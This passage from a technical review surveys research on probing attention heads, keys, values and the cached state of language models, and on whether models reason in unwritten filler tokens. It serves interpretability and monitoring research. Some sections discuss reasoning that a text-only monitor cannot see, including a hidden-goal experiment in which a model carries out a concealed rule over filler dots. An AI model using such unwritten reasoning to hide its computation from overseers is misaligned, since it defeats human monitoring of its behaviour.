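The rows for the first name come closest to a test of cached values in a language model. The contribution of a single earlier token $j$ through one head is

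$$\alpha_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

which is the token's cached value, scaled by the attention weight and projected. Popovič and Färber took only the last token of the first name and lost about 25 points compared with using all tokens. The values at that one position evidently contain some information about the relation, since 65% is far above chance, but most of what the probe uses comes from other positions. A researcher who replaced the head outputs with the cached values of a single token should not expect to keep their accuracy.

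Whatever their accuracy, probes on head outputs let an auditor see which words caused a prediction. The probe and the sum over tokens are both linear, so the probe's score splits exactly into one part for each head and earlier token. Popovič and Färber used this to check for errors caused by misleading words, and found that only a small fraction of errors were of this kind.

### True and false answers

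*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced head-level probes for truthfulness. The method trains a linear probe on each head's output, using labelled true and false answers, and picks the heads whose probes are most accurate. As the model generates text, the method shifts those heads' outputs in the direction that the probes associate with truth.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of probe as a baseline for detecting wrong answers. The probes were applied at the last token of the model's response, on two sets of factual questions and one of reasoning problems. The head probe uses the single head that did best on separate validation data. The table shows average AUROC in percent. The last column is the paper's own method, a small transformer that reads the residual vectors of all layers at that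 token.

| Model | Best single head | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 64.0 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | 81.2 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.0 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 73.5 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 66.1 | 68.1 |

The single-head probe does clearly worse than the residual-stream probe in the three older 7B models, about the same in Llama-3.1-8B and better in Gemma 2B. In the 7B models, its input has only 128 entries, compared with 4,096 for the residual-stream probe. When Suresh and colleagues added more sampled answers to the training set, the head probe gained 5 points in Llama 7B and nearly 8 in Vicuna, while the last-layer residual probe lost 2 points in Llama and gained less than half a point in Vicuna. So part of the head probe's deficit came from difficulty fitting the probe or finding the right head.

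Finding the right head among 1,024 is difficult because some will score well by chance. If no head contained any signal and a researcher tested each head's probe on 100 true and 100 false answers, AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 1,024 independent heads would be expected to reach about 0.63, but it would fall back to 0.5 on new answers. Suresh and colleagues avoided reporting such flukes by choosing the head on validation data and scoring it on test data. The same precaution matters for any claim about a "truthfulness head", because the head that scores highest on one data set will usually score lower on others.

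An earlier result favours the residual stream more consistently. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried to predict how much a model knows about an entity, such as Napoleon, from how it processes the name. They took 3,472 entities with about five questions each, fed the model a short phrase ending in the entity's name, and trained a linear layer with a sigmoid to predict the share of questions the model would answer correctly. They tested six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families.

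Predictions from hidden states correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Predictions from attention outputs correlated at 0.50 to 0.63, lower by 0.04 to 0.08 in every model. For predicting how much of a generated biography would be true, the two correlations were almost equal in Vicuna 13B, at 0.66 and 0.65.

Gottesman and Geva averaged the hidden states over three layers about three-quarters of the way up the network, where earlier work had found that models gather facts about an entity. They took the attention outputs only from the last layer, where the model is predicting the next word and the attention output is unlikely to concern the entity. The comparison gives a good reason to read entity knowledge from the upper-middle layers, but it doesn't show whether attention outputs from those layers would have done as well.

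### Where the heads look

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, studied vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their detector uses only the attention weights, not the head outputs. For each head, it computes the share of attention on the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own words so far. Because these four shares sum to one, three log ratios can describe them. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so this gives 3,072 numbers per token, compared with 131,072 for the outputs of all its heads.

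The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the six models tested. All three detectors are linear. POPE and AMBER consist of yes-or-no questions, and the other two benchmarks use written captions.

| Benchmark | Last hidden state | Head outputs, all layers | Attention shares, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 94.0 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| AMBER | 96.5 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| M-HalDetect | 74.9 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
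| COCO-Caption | 90.6 | 93.9 | 94.5 |

The small summary beat the full head outputs in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 2.6 points. Some of that lead may come from the summary's smaller size, since a probe on the full outputs has 131,072 weights and can overfit more easily. Keeping the heads separate made a much larger difference. When Wang and colleagues averaged the raw shares over the heads in each layer, the score for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO-Caption fell from 92.6 to 82.7.

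Probes on head outputs beat probes on the last hidden state on every benchmark, by 8.5 points on M-HalDetect, but they read every layer instead of one. When Suresh and colleagues read residual vectors from all layers instead of only the last, scores rose by 0.1 to 2.5 points, so the small leads on POPE and AMBER could easily come from the extra layers. The lead on M-HalDetect is larger than any of those gains, although the models and tasks differ. Only a probe on hidden states from all layers could show how much of that lead comes from the heads.

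This study suggests that the way a head distributes its attention can be as informative as what it collects. It does not show that cached keys reveal hallucinations, because the attention weights depend on the current token's query as well as on the keys. The researchers also tested what they call the value-vector norm, a single number per head, which scored between 52 and 75 on the yes-or-no benchmarks. Their notation uses the same symbol for the head output, so this number may not measure cached values either.

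### Keys and values in a robot model

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) probes keys and values directly, but in a world action model rather than a chat model. A world action model predicts how a robot's camera view will change and which movements the robot should make. The paper's model, OpenWAM, was developed from a video generator. A separate text encoder supplies the instruction to its image tokens through cross-attention, in which one set of tokens takes in information from another.

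Models of this kind often repeat a movement from training whatever the instruction says. One experiment tested whether the image tokens still represent the object that the instruction names. The model was given 256 scenes with 515 instructions, so that the same picture came with "pick up the red cup" in one run and "pick up the green cup" in another. A linear probe then had to distinguish the patches of the named object from those of the other objects. A probe that used no information about the instruction would score exactly 50%, since each object is the correct answer in only one of the two runs.

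They trained a probe at nine sites in each of 30 layers, for a total of 270 locations. The sites were the queries, keys, values and outputs of self-attention, the outputs of cross-attention, the MLP's addition to the residual stream, and the residual stream itself at three points. Mean accuracy across all locations was 51.5% in the original model and 77.5% after the model was trained on examples in which the instruction made a difference. The number of locations where accuracy reached 90% rose from zero to 91.

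These averages cover all nine sites together. Ji and colleagues show the gain at each site in a heat map but give no number for keys or values alone. In their significance tests, 257 of the 270 cells improved. Keys and values account for 60 cells, so the object became easier to read in at least 47 of them, even if all 13 exceptions were keys or values. This is good evidence that linear probes can pick up the instruction from keys and values, but it doesn't establish whether they do so better or worse than from the residual stream. They also took the keys and values before any rotation or normalisation, where every linear probe on them has an equivalent on the layer's normalised input.

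The same study separately swapped keys and values in another robot model, Motus, using pairs of instructions that differed by one word. While Motus processed one instruction, the researchers replaced the keys in its cross-attention in layers 1 to 10 with keys computed from the other instruction, during the first step of generation. This moved the robot's planned motion an average of 87.5% of the way toward the other instruction's motion, and the robot switched to the other behaviour in 28 of 36 trials. Swapping the values instead had almost no effect and caused no switches. The trials came from the 6 of 87 instruction sets in which the wording changed the robot's behaviour, and they concerned only which arm to use or where an object was. The keys and values also belonged to the instruction's words in a separate encoder, so they differ from the cached keys and values of a language model.

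### Margins that remain after the confounds

In chemistry, MLP probes beat residual-stream probes by the largest margin here that selection, probe size and coverage can't explain, because He and colleagues' probes all used the same number of inputs from the same layers and tokens. Under the same conditions, attention-output probes beat residual-stream probes by two or three points in biology for Qwen and Gemma. This advantage is modest, but it could matter for a monitor that has to work at very low false-alarm rates.

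The evidence also supports keeping heads separate. Doing so helps in relation classification and hallucination detection, and neither result depends on choosing a head by its test score. The results in which attention probes did worse are weaker evidence, because one study probed attention only in the last layer and the other limited the probe to a single head.

These margins don't carry over to keys and values, because a probe on one cached value doesn't benefit from the model's attention weights. The results of value aggregation mostly concern similarity between texts, so they don't show how well such a probe would do either. A direct test in a language model would train probes on keys, values and normalised residual vectors from the same layers and positions, with the same labels and tuning. No study here did that for knowledge or safety.

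## What keys hold and what values hold

The cache holds a key and a value for each token. The key is used only to set the token's weight, while the value is what the attention head collects. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) explain in *Key-value memory in the brain* that with separate vectors, keys can be easy to tell apart while values preserve the content accurately. Finding a fact by probing a key therefore supports a different conclusion from finding it by probing a value.

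### Two people and two objects

Suppose a prompt reads "Anna has the lamp. Ben has the drum. Ben has the", and one attention head has to retrieve the right object. Its values at "lamp" and "drum" contain the identity of each object. If its keys record only that each token is an object, both tokens get the same score and, ignoring all other tokens, the head outputs an equal mixture of the two values. If the key at "drum" also marks the drum as Ben's, and the query matches that mark, the scores might be 4 for "drum" and 0 for "lamp", which gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The values are the same in both cases, so a probe on the value at "drum" would detect a drum perfectly whether or not the key marked it as Ben's.

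In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) tested keys and values separately in real models by hiding a seven-digit code in a long document. With the real keys and artificial values, 70 to 99% of the attention paid to distant text still went to the right passage, but the model read the code in none of 16 trials.

Retrieval can also fail when the keys and values are both intact. Oskin placed each code next to a "handle" word, added three similar codes as decoys, and asked for the code either by its handle or by a description that shared no content word with the passage, such as "the pet" for "the cat". With the code 32,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B gave the right code in 72 of 81 trials when the question used the handle, but in only 6 of 81 when it used a description. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B gave the right code in 77 of 82 trials with the handle and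 in none with a description. Descriptions worked well when the code was only a thousand tokens back. Having Mistral first name the described thing raised its score from 9 to 56 out of 81. The code was still in the cache, where a value probe might have found it, but the model could rarely retrieve it from far back without the matching word.

A model may be able to retrieve a fact in one direction but not the other. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They reasoned that to answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model must use Beth's name to look up her place in the family, move to her mother's place, and look up the name attached to it. The first lookup requires the name in the key and the place in the value, and the second requires the reverse.

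They tested this by replacing chosen keys and values with averages over prompts that used other names, which removes the identities but keeps the family structure. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of the first half of the memory and the values of the second half, but not with the opposite arrangement. The researchers then edited only the values that supplied Alice's name, copying them from a prompt about a woman called Daisy. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. After such an edit, there is no single belief about Beth's mother for a probe to find.

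A token's key and value also can't contain information from later tokens. In "Ben has the drum", the model computes the key and value at "Ben" before it reads "drum". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that a token like "Ben" can still provide an address that a later token links to the object. So "Ben" may help the model retrieve the drum even if a probe can't find the drum there.

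The reverse mismatch also occurs. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) probed the residual stream of Qwen3-32B while it read descriptions of several characters. They could decode a character's trait both from that character's own description and from the next character's. But the model used only the copy in the character's own description to answer questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?" The two copies lie in nearly unrelated directions, so a query that matches one can easily fail to match the other.

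### A query is a probe that the model applies

A linear probe on a key multiplies it by a fixed vector $w$, and the model multiplies the same key by a query. Each query thus works like a linear probe, except that the model computes a new one at every token. To find out whether attention responds to some direction $u$ in key space, a researcher can average over the queries that actually occur:

$$\text{use}(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[(q \cdot u)^2\right]$$

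If this is zero, nothing along $u$ affects the head's attention, though a probe may still read it with perfect accuracy. For example, if every query has the form $(a, 0)$, the second entry of the key never affects attention, however well it separates true statements from false ones. Where several query heads share a key head, the average has to cover all of those query heads.

Even a direction that queries do use can have no effect. Suppose every key contains the same extra component $c$. It raises all the scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it:

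$$\frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j + q \cdot c}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m + q \cdot c}} = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m}}$$

A property of a whole text, such as whether it is a harmful request, could appear in every key in this way without changing how the head distributes its attention. The first token is a likely exception, since its key can't depend on later tokens. If the component were missing only from that key, it would shift attention between the first token and the rest. This could matter because Oskin found that about 60% of Mistral-7B's attention goes to "sinks", which are tokens, such as the first, that receive a head's attention when it has nothing to retrieve.

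An experiment with token positions shows how much a key's usefulness depends on its query. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) kept the same selected passages in Qwen2-7B's cache and changed only the position numbers used by the rotary encoding, so the keys' content stayed the same. Accuracy on questions about long chat histories was 26.4% with the original positions. Renumbering the stored keys to close the gaps between them, but leaving the question at its original position, cut accuracy to 8.4%. Moving the question along with the keys raised it to 36.2%.

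### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for directions that queries and keys share. For one attention head and one chosen feature, the method works as follows:

1. Collect many queries $q$. Pair each with a key $k^+$ that matches it on the feature and a key $k^-$ that does not, keeping other differences as small as possible.
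2. Average the products of their entries, separately for the matched and mismatched pairs. With 128 entries per head, each average is a 128 × 128 matrix.
3. Subtract one matrix from the other. Whatever does not depend on the feature cancels:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q^\top k^+\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q^\top k^-\right]$$

4. Apply a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$. The leading columns of $U$ are directions in query space, and those of $V$ are the matching directions in key space. The number needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size is the feature's rank.
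5. Swap two keys' coordinates along those directions, and check whether attention moves from one token to the other.

On small attention heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for all its features. When the head had too few dimensions, the features overlapped and the method did not separate them cleanly.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues first studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each category, such as fruits or animals, had rank one. That result follows partly from the design. All the queries for one category ask for the same thing, so if queries and keys otherwise vary independently,

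$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q]^\top\left(\mathbb{E}[k^+] - \mathbb{E}[k^-]\right)$$

which cannot have a rank above one. The intervention is better evidence. Swapping coordinates in the five-dimensional space for five categories moved much more attention than swapping in a random space of the same size, though not all of it.

The binding results are directly relevant to the Anna and Ben example. Each prompt described nine items in lettered boxes and ended with a question, such as which box the jam was in. The keys at the box letters contained two kinds of information that matched the query. One was the order of the pair, such as "second item, second box", which usually took up two or three dimensions. The other was the identity of the item in the box, which usually took up nine or ten. Swapping either moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. About a dozen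 of a key's 128 dimensions can thus account for much of how these heads find the right pair. These features left part of the attention scores unexplained, and the method finds only features that researchers think to look for.

### Features in pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from a ready-made list of features. At Anthropic, they trained sparse autoencoders to split the residual vector at each position into a sum of features. If $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the strengths of the features $f_m$ at the query's position and $g_n$ at the key's, then, leaving aside the normalisation, the rotation and the autoencoder's error,

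$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \,(f_m W_Q) \cdot (g_n W_K)$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which predicts "Sally" when "Aunt" comes up again in a story about "Aunt Sally". Part of the score came from features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed those features only from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

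Their multiple-choice example is closer to the kind of knowledge that probes are used to find. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku picked 1945 through heads that attend more to tokens whose keys contain a "correct answer" feature. Weakening this feature at the right option and adding it at a wrong one changed the model's answer. Keys can therefore carry a judgement about correctness that the model uses. But the researchers found that feature in the residual stream, so a key probe isn't the only kind that could detect it.

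In other cases the important information is in the query. Given the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", Haiku answers "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model produce synonyms of "small" instead, while suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a weaker effect. A probe on the cached keys would miss the query-side information, which had the larger effect here. The method also explains one token's score at a time, whereas attention depends on how the tokens' scores compare.

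Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, learned features from GPT-2 Small by training two small networks, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce a layer's attention weights from a few active features at a time. They then trained a mask to delete every pair of features not needed to reproduce those weights. The mask deleted more than 99.9% of the roughly 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head. Between 256 and 524 key features per layer remained in use.

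When they instead tried to reproduce the keys and queries themselves, they needed around 16,000 features to get attention weights of similar quality. Much of the variation in keys is apparently carried over from the residual stream without affecting attention, and a key probe can pick it up by mistake. But GPT-2 Small is old and tiny, and the researchers say they probably did not train their networks optimally.

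A newer approach, used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), splits the model's weights instead of its vectors. In one example, the active parts of the key matrix at an opening angle bracket related to attending to the previous token and to formatting boundaries. Several active parts of the value matrix were specific to angle brackets. The key thus helped a later token attend to the bracket, and the value carried the type of symbol.

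### Damaging keys and values separately

Engineers who compress the cache often alter keys and values separately and measure how much worse the model performs. In *VFOLD*, Verma, Kim and colleagues (2026) averaged the keys, or the values, of each pair of neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B, except for the first 4 and the latest 128 tokens. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced half the heads' keys or values with linear predictions from other heads. In *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, Gupta and Li (2026) added random noise at 3% of the typical size of the entries.

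| Change to the cache | Measure | Intact | Keys changed | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average neighbouring layers, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | 80.7% | 2.7% | 79.5% |
| Predict half the heads from others, Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy on six maths tests | 36.8% | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| Add noise, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same top token as the intact cache | 100% | 61.7% | 99.2% |

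Much of the large gap in the first row may come from the softmax rather than from keys mattering more. Neighbouring layers' keys have almost no cosine similarity, so averaging them roughly halves the useful part of every score and adds noise. If the right token scores 8 and a thousand others score 0, the right token gets 75% of the weight. Halving its score to 4 cuts that to 5%. Halving the useful part of a value only halves the signal that arrives.

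Values also survive averaging less well than that row suggests. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, plain averaging of values cut the average score from 92.5 to 79.6. On the task of finding the most common words in a list, the score collapsed from 81.8 to 2.2. Verma and colleagues recovered most of this by first aligning the two layers' values. They could do so without changing the model, because any invertible matrix $T$ cancels out between the values and the output matrix:

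$$(A\,V\,T)\,(T^{-1} W_O) = A\,V\,W_O$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the values. Rotary encoding rules out most such changes for keys. The identity also weakens any conclusion drawn from cosines between values, including the embedding results above. Two models that behave identically on every input can have different cosines between their values, because $T$ can stretch one direction and shrink another. An unrestricted linear probe would do equally well on both models.

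The second row shows the reverse, with a loss of 2.0 points from predicting keys and 4.3 from predicting values. Keys overlap more across heads than values do. A linear map from five other heads explained on average 76% of the variance in a head's keys. *Linear Predictability* attributes this to training, during which the key matrices within a layer come to read overlapping parts of the residual stream while the value matrices stay nearly orthogonal. Keys can therefore be more redundant than values and also more sensitive to a given amount of error.

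That sensitivity has practical consequences, but they provide little evidence about what the model knows. *Quantize What Counts* (2025) argues for storing keys at higher precision than values. Gupta and Li found that the benefit depends on the rounding method. With a simple method, a larger model accepted proposed tokens more often when keys had 8 bits and values had 4 than with the opposite split, a difference of 10.9 percentage points. The simple method let a few unusually large entries set the scale for the whole key vector, and the advantage vanished when each entry had its own scale across tokens. Those large entries are also a reason to rescale each entry when training a probe on keys.

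*LowRAM* (Delgado, Hazard and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds values from the keys of the same head and layer. While the model reads a text, the method trains a small network to turn each key into its value, and stores corrections for the tokens the network gets most wrong. In Mistral-7B, rebuilding values from these keys preserved performance better than using the other sources tested. Combined with compressed keys, the method kept about 98% or more of the original scores for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at a third of the memory. This shows that much of what values contain is also in the keys, but it doesn't show that a single linear map could recover it, because the network is nonlinear and adapts to each text. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) instead trains models to compute the content part of their keys from stored values through a linear map.

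### Choosing where to probe

A value is the more natural place to look for what a token can pass on, and a key for what the token is paired with. That is a reason to study them separately when investigating how a model retrieves information, but not to expect that probing either will work better than probing the residual vector the model computed them from.

Values may be a weak source for properties that depend on context, such as whether a statement is false. Oskin split the values of distant tokens in one document into a part determined by the token itself and a part determined by its surroundings. The token's own part kept 84% of the benefit the model got from reading those values, and the contextual part kept 18%. These figures measure how much each part helps the model predict text, so the contextual part could still contain a clear signal about truth. A probe restricted to values should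 probably cover many heads, because the heads' value matrices overlap so little, while a key probe may lose less by reading only a few.

Compression results are a poor guide to how accurate a probe will be. Averaging two layers' keys ruined Llama's arithmetic, yet a linear probe on the averaged keys has no softmax to magnify the damage:

$$\frac{k^{(1)} + k^{(2)}}{2} \cdot w = \frac{k^{(1)} \cdot w}{2} + \frac{k^{(2)} \cdot w}{2}$$

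If the second layer's keys add little along $w$, the probe ranks examples almost as before. Conversely, a compression method can preserve every benchmark score while removing a direction that a probe relied on but no query uses. In a related result, Delgado and colleagues found that the reconstructions with the lowest error did not always give the best performance.

To judge whether the model can retrieve a fact, a researcher needs the queries as well as the keys, so a probe that runs only on the saved cache isn't enough.

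## Does later reasoning depend on what is cached but not written?

Some large language models answer questions more accurately when a row of dots separates the question from the answer. The dots are the same every time, so whatever the model works out at those positions exists only in its internal vectors. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used these filler tokens to test whether models rely on results they have cached but never written. They studied DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion), whereas most evidence on pre-caching comes from small models.

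### Reasoning over dots

In each of the four tasks, the model needs an intermediate value that it is not allowed to write down. To add 93 to the age at which Mozart died, it has to retrieve 35. Other questions ask for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, or for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. The system-of-equations task involves no retrieved facts. Given $bec = 50$ and $cad = 2bec - 21$, the model needs $cad = 79$ to work out that $2cad - 29 = 129$. The prompt included an instruction to answer at once and five solved examples with the same kind of filler.

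| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a retrieved name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations (easier version for Kimi) | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Counting and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences did worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to process the question, since tokens before the question can't attend to it. The effect isn't universal, as Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

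In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted that two older commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it, and asked whether transformers could learn to use it. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of digit tuples, the model has to say whether any three sum to zero modulo 10 in every position. For example, (7,5), (2,2) and (1,3) sum to (10,10), which is (0,0) modulo 10.

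Filler makes this puzzle easier because the model can divide the work among the dots. At each dot, it can add up one pair of tuples in one layer and check for a third that cancels the sum in the next. At the answer token, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. On lists of 12 tuples, the model reached 100% accuracy with filler and 66% without it, which is close to guessing. But it learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that listed the sums of pairs. When it was trained on filler alone, its accuracy on lists of 14 was about 71%, no better than without filler. Because the model processes the dots in parallel, they can't replace a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

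DeepSeek V3 appears to use the filler dots to relay information from the question to the answer. At layer 40, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention goes to the question when there is no filler. With filler, this falls to 3 or 4%, while 13% goes to the filler if there are ten dots and 18% if there are a hundred. The dots in turn attend to the question and to earlier dots.

### Swapping the cache at the dots

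Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not whether the answer depends on the information there. To test that, Brauer and colleagues transplanted cache entries between pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. For example, the target question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor question for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93, which is 167. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on both questions, copied the donor's keys and values into the target's cache in every layer but only at the filler positions, and checked how highly the model then ranked 167 as its next token.

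Across 500 pairs with 100 dots each, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of the cases where it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly. The target question was still in the cache, so the model could partly work out the original answer, which may be why it rarely gave the donor's answer.

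The transplant also partly works for values the model has to compute. Across 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases but matched the donor's in only 6%, so when the transplant changed the answer, it usually disrupted the computation without fully replacing it.

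Brauer and colleagues also ran a more precise version of the test, to check whether the model uses the numbers at the positions where a researcher can read them. For sums of two atomic numbers with 50 dots, they applied the logit lens at each filler position. They counted a number as readable at a position if, at some layer, the lens ranked it above all other numbers in more than 15% of correctly answered examples. They then varied one of the two numbers and transplanted the readable positions and the other positions separately.

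| Number varied | Positions replaced | Places gained by the donor's answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | the 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | the 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Twelve positions account for 93% of the effect for the first number, and 16 account for 85% for the second. Replacing the remaining positions, which cover three times as much of the filler, had far less effect, so general disruption from splicing two caches together can't explain the difference.

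This is strong evidence that later computation depends on unwritten content in the cache. It doesn't show that a probe should read keys and values, because Brauer and colleagues decoded the numbers from the residual stream and used the cache only for the causal test. Replacing the residual vectors that enter each layer at the dots would have had the same effect on the answer. The transplant also moves keys and values together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

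Their decoding method needs no labels. It applies the logit lens to the residual vectors at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracts the average over all examples, and adds up each token's scores. In the one-fact task, the retrieved number was among the top two numeric tokens in 85% of DeepSeek's correct answers. For sums of two facts, both numbers took the top two places in 35% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 74% of Kimi's. DeepSeek's figure rose from 35% to 82% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted the 50 highest-scoring tokens, but fell to 36% when the researchers removed every token that wasn't a number, so Claude evidently relied on clues such as element names. In the equations task, where the prompt contains no such clues, the middle value was in the top two 82% of the time, and Claude's interpretation didn't improve on that.

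The logit lens also showed which step failed when the model answered incorrectly. When the model got the sum of two facts wrong, both numbers still appeared at the dots but their total did not, so the model had retrieved the facts without adding them. A text-only monitor could not identify the failed step, because the text would contain only the same row of dots and a wrong number.

### Better accuracy can have other causes

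Without a transplant, a gain from filler is much weaker evidence of stored reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 11 points on arithmetic, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not improve significantly on either task. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. That model wrote out its reasoning in roughly 90% of its outputs despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those outputs, which may have left mostly easy problems.

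One of their control experiments shows that filler can help without storing anything about the question. With no solved examples in the prompt, adding counting tokens as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%. In that case, the cached filler can't have contained information about the question, so transplanting it from one question to another should change nothing. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may instead redistribute attention or shift positions.

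Their hidden-goal experiment is closer to the behavior a monitor is meant to catch. The system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd, and to multiply normally otherwise. The factors' last digits are enough to decide, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are. Filler raised Opus's success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the rest. On two harder rules, which depended on remainders after division by 3 and 7, Opus improved little or not at all. Qwen3-235B improved far more on the odd products, from 0% to 98.8%, but its multiplication became less accurate.

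In a separate task, where the model counted the variables in a piece of code, probes recovered the answer more often from filler that improved the model's accuracy more. The researchers averaged Qwen3-235B's residual vectors over the filler and trained a linear probe on the average. With a list of animal names as filler, the probe picked the correct answer up to 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With Fibonacci numbers, which improved the model's accuracy only slightly, the probe reached 55%. Probes on single filler positions found nothing useful.

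### Conclusions stored at later tokens

Ordinary text also contains tokens that carry little meaning, such as punctuation and line breaks, and models may use them in a similar way. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, studied prompts with a rule and a detail that can change. Suppose a company's policy is to cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and the status then changes to "shipped". A program could save time by updating only the keys and values at the status, but the model then acts as if the order were still pending.

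Li scored each kind of cache update by how much of the change in the model's decision it could produce. A score of 0 means the model decides as it did with the old prompt, and 1 means it decides as if it had read the new prompt from the start.

| Part of the cache updated | Share of the decision recovered |
|---|---|
| The status itself (Llama-3.1-8B) | −0.03 |
| Everything after the status | 1.0 |
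| The eight most influential later positions (three models) | 0.74–0.79 |
| Eight random later positions (three models) | at most 0.035 |

To test whether the later tokens only contained copies of the status, Li also kept the status fixed and changed one word in the rule, which reversed the correct action. Transplanting the later tokens' keys and values carried over essentially the whole reversal, while transplanting the changed word's carried over almost none of it. The model had therefore computed a conclusion while reading the prompt and stored it. When Li inserted the opposite conclusion at those later positions, the model followed it even though it contradicted the status in the prompt.

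The concentration in a few positions was weaker on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random positions recovered 0.48 of the decision and the best eight recovered 0.95. The model reads the original detail more directly when the question is only about that detail.

These results support probing earlier positions during generation. Linear probes on the residual stream could decode the conclusion at the later tokens about a third of the way up the network, but the conclusion settled at the decision token only about three-quarters of the way up. A probe in the lower half of the network would therefore find the conclusion at a punctuation mark but could miss it at the newest token. After a partial update, a probe at the status would decode "shipped" even though the model was about to cancel the order.

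When Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought before deciding, however, updating the status alone was enough, because the model reread the status while reasoning. Its conclusion then depended more on what it had just written than on what it had cached while reading.

### When the text does not determine the cache

In all the experiments so far, except the transplants and other deliberate edits, rerunning the model on the same text would rebuild the same cache. This is no longer true when a program deletes part of the text but keeps keys and values that the model computed while that part was still visible.

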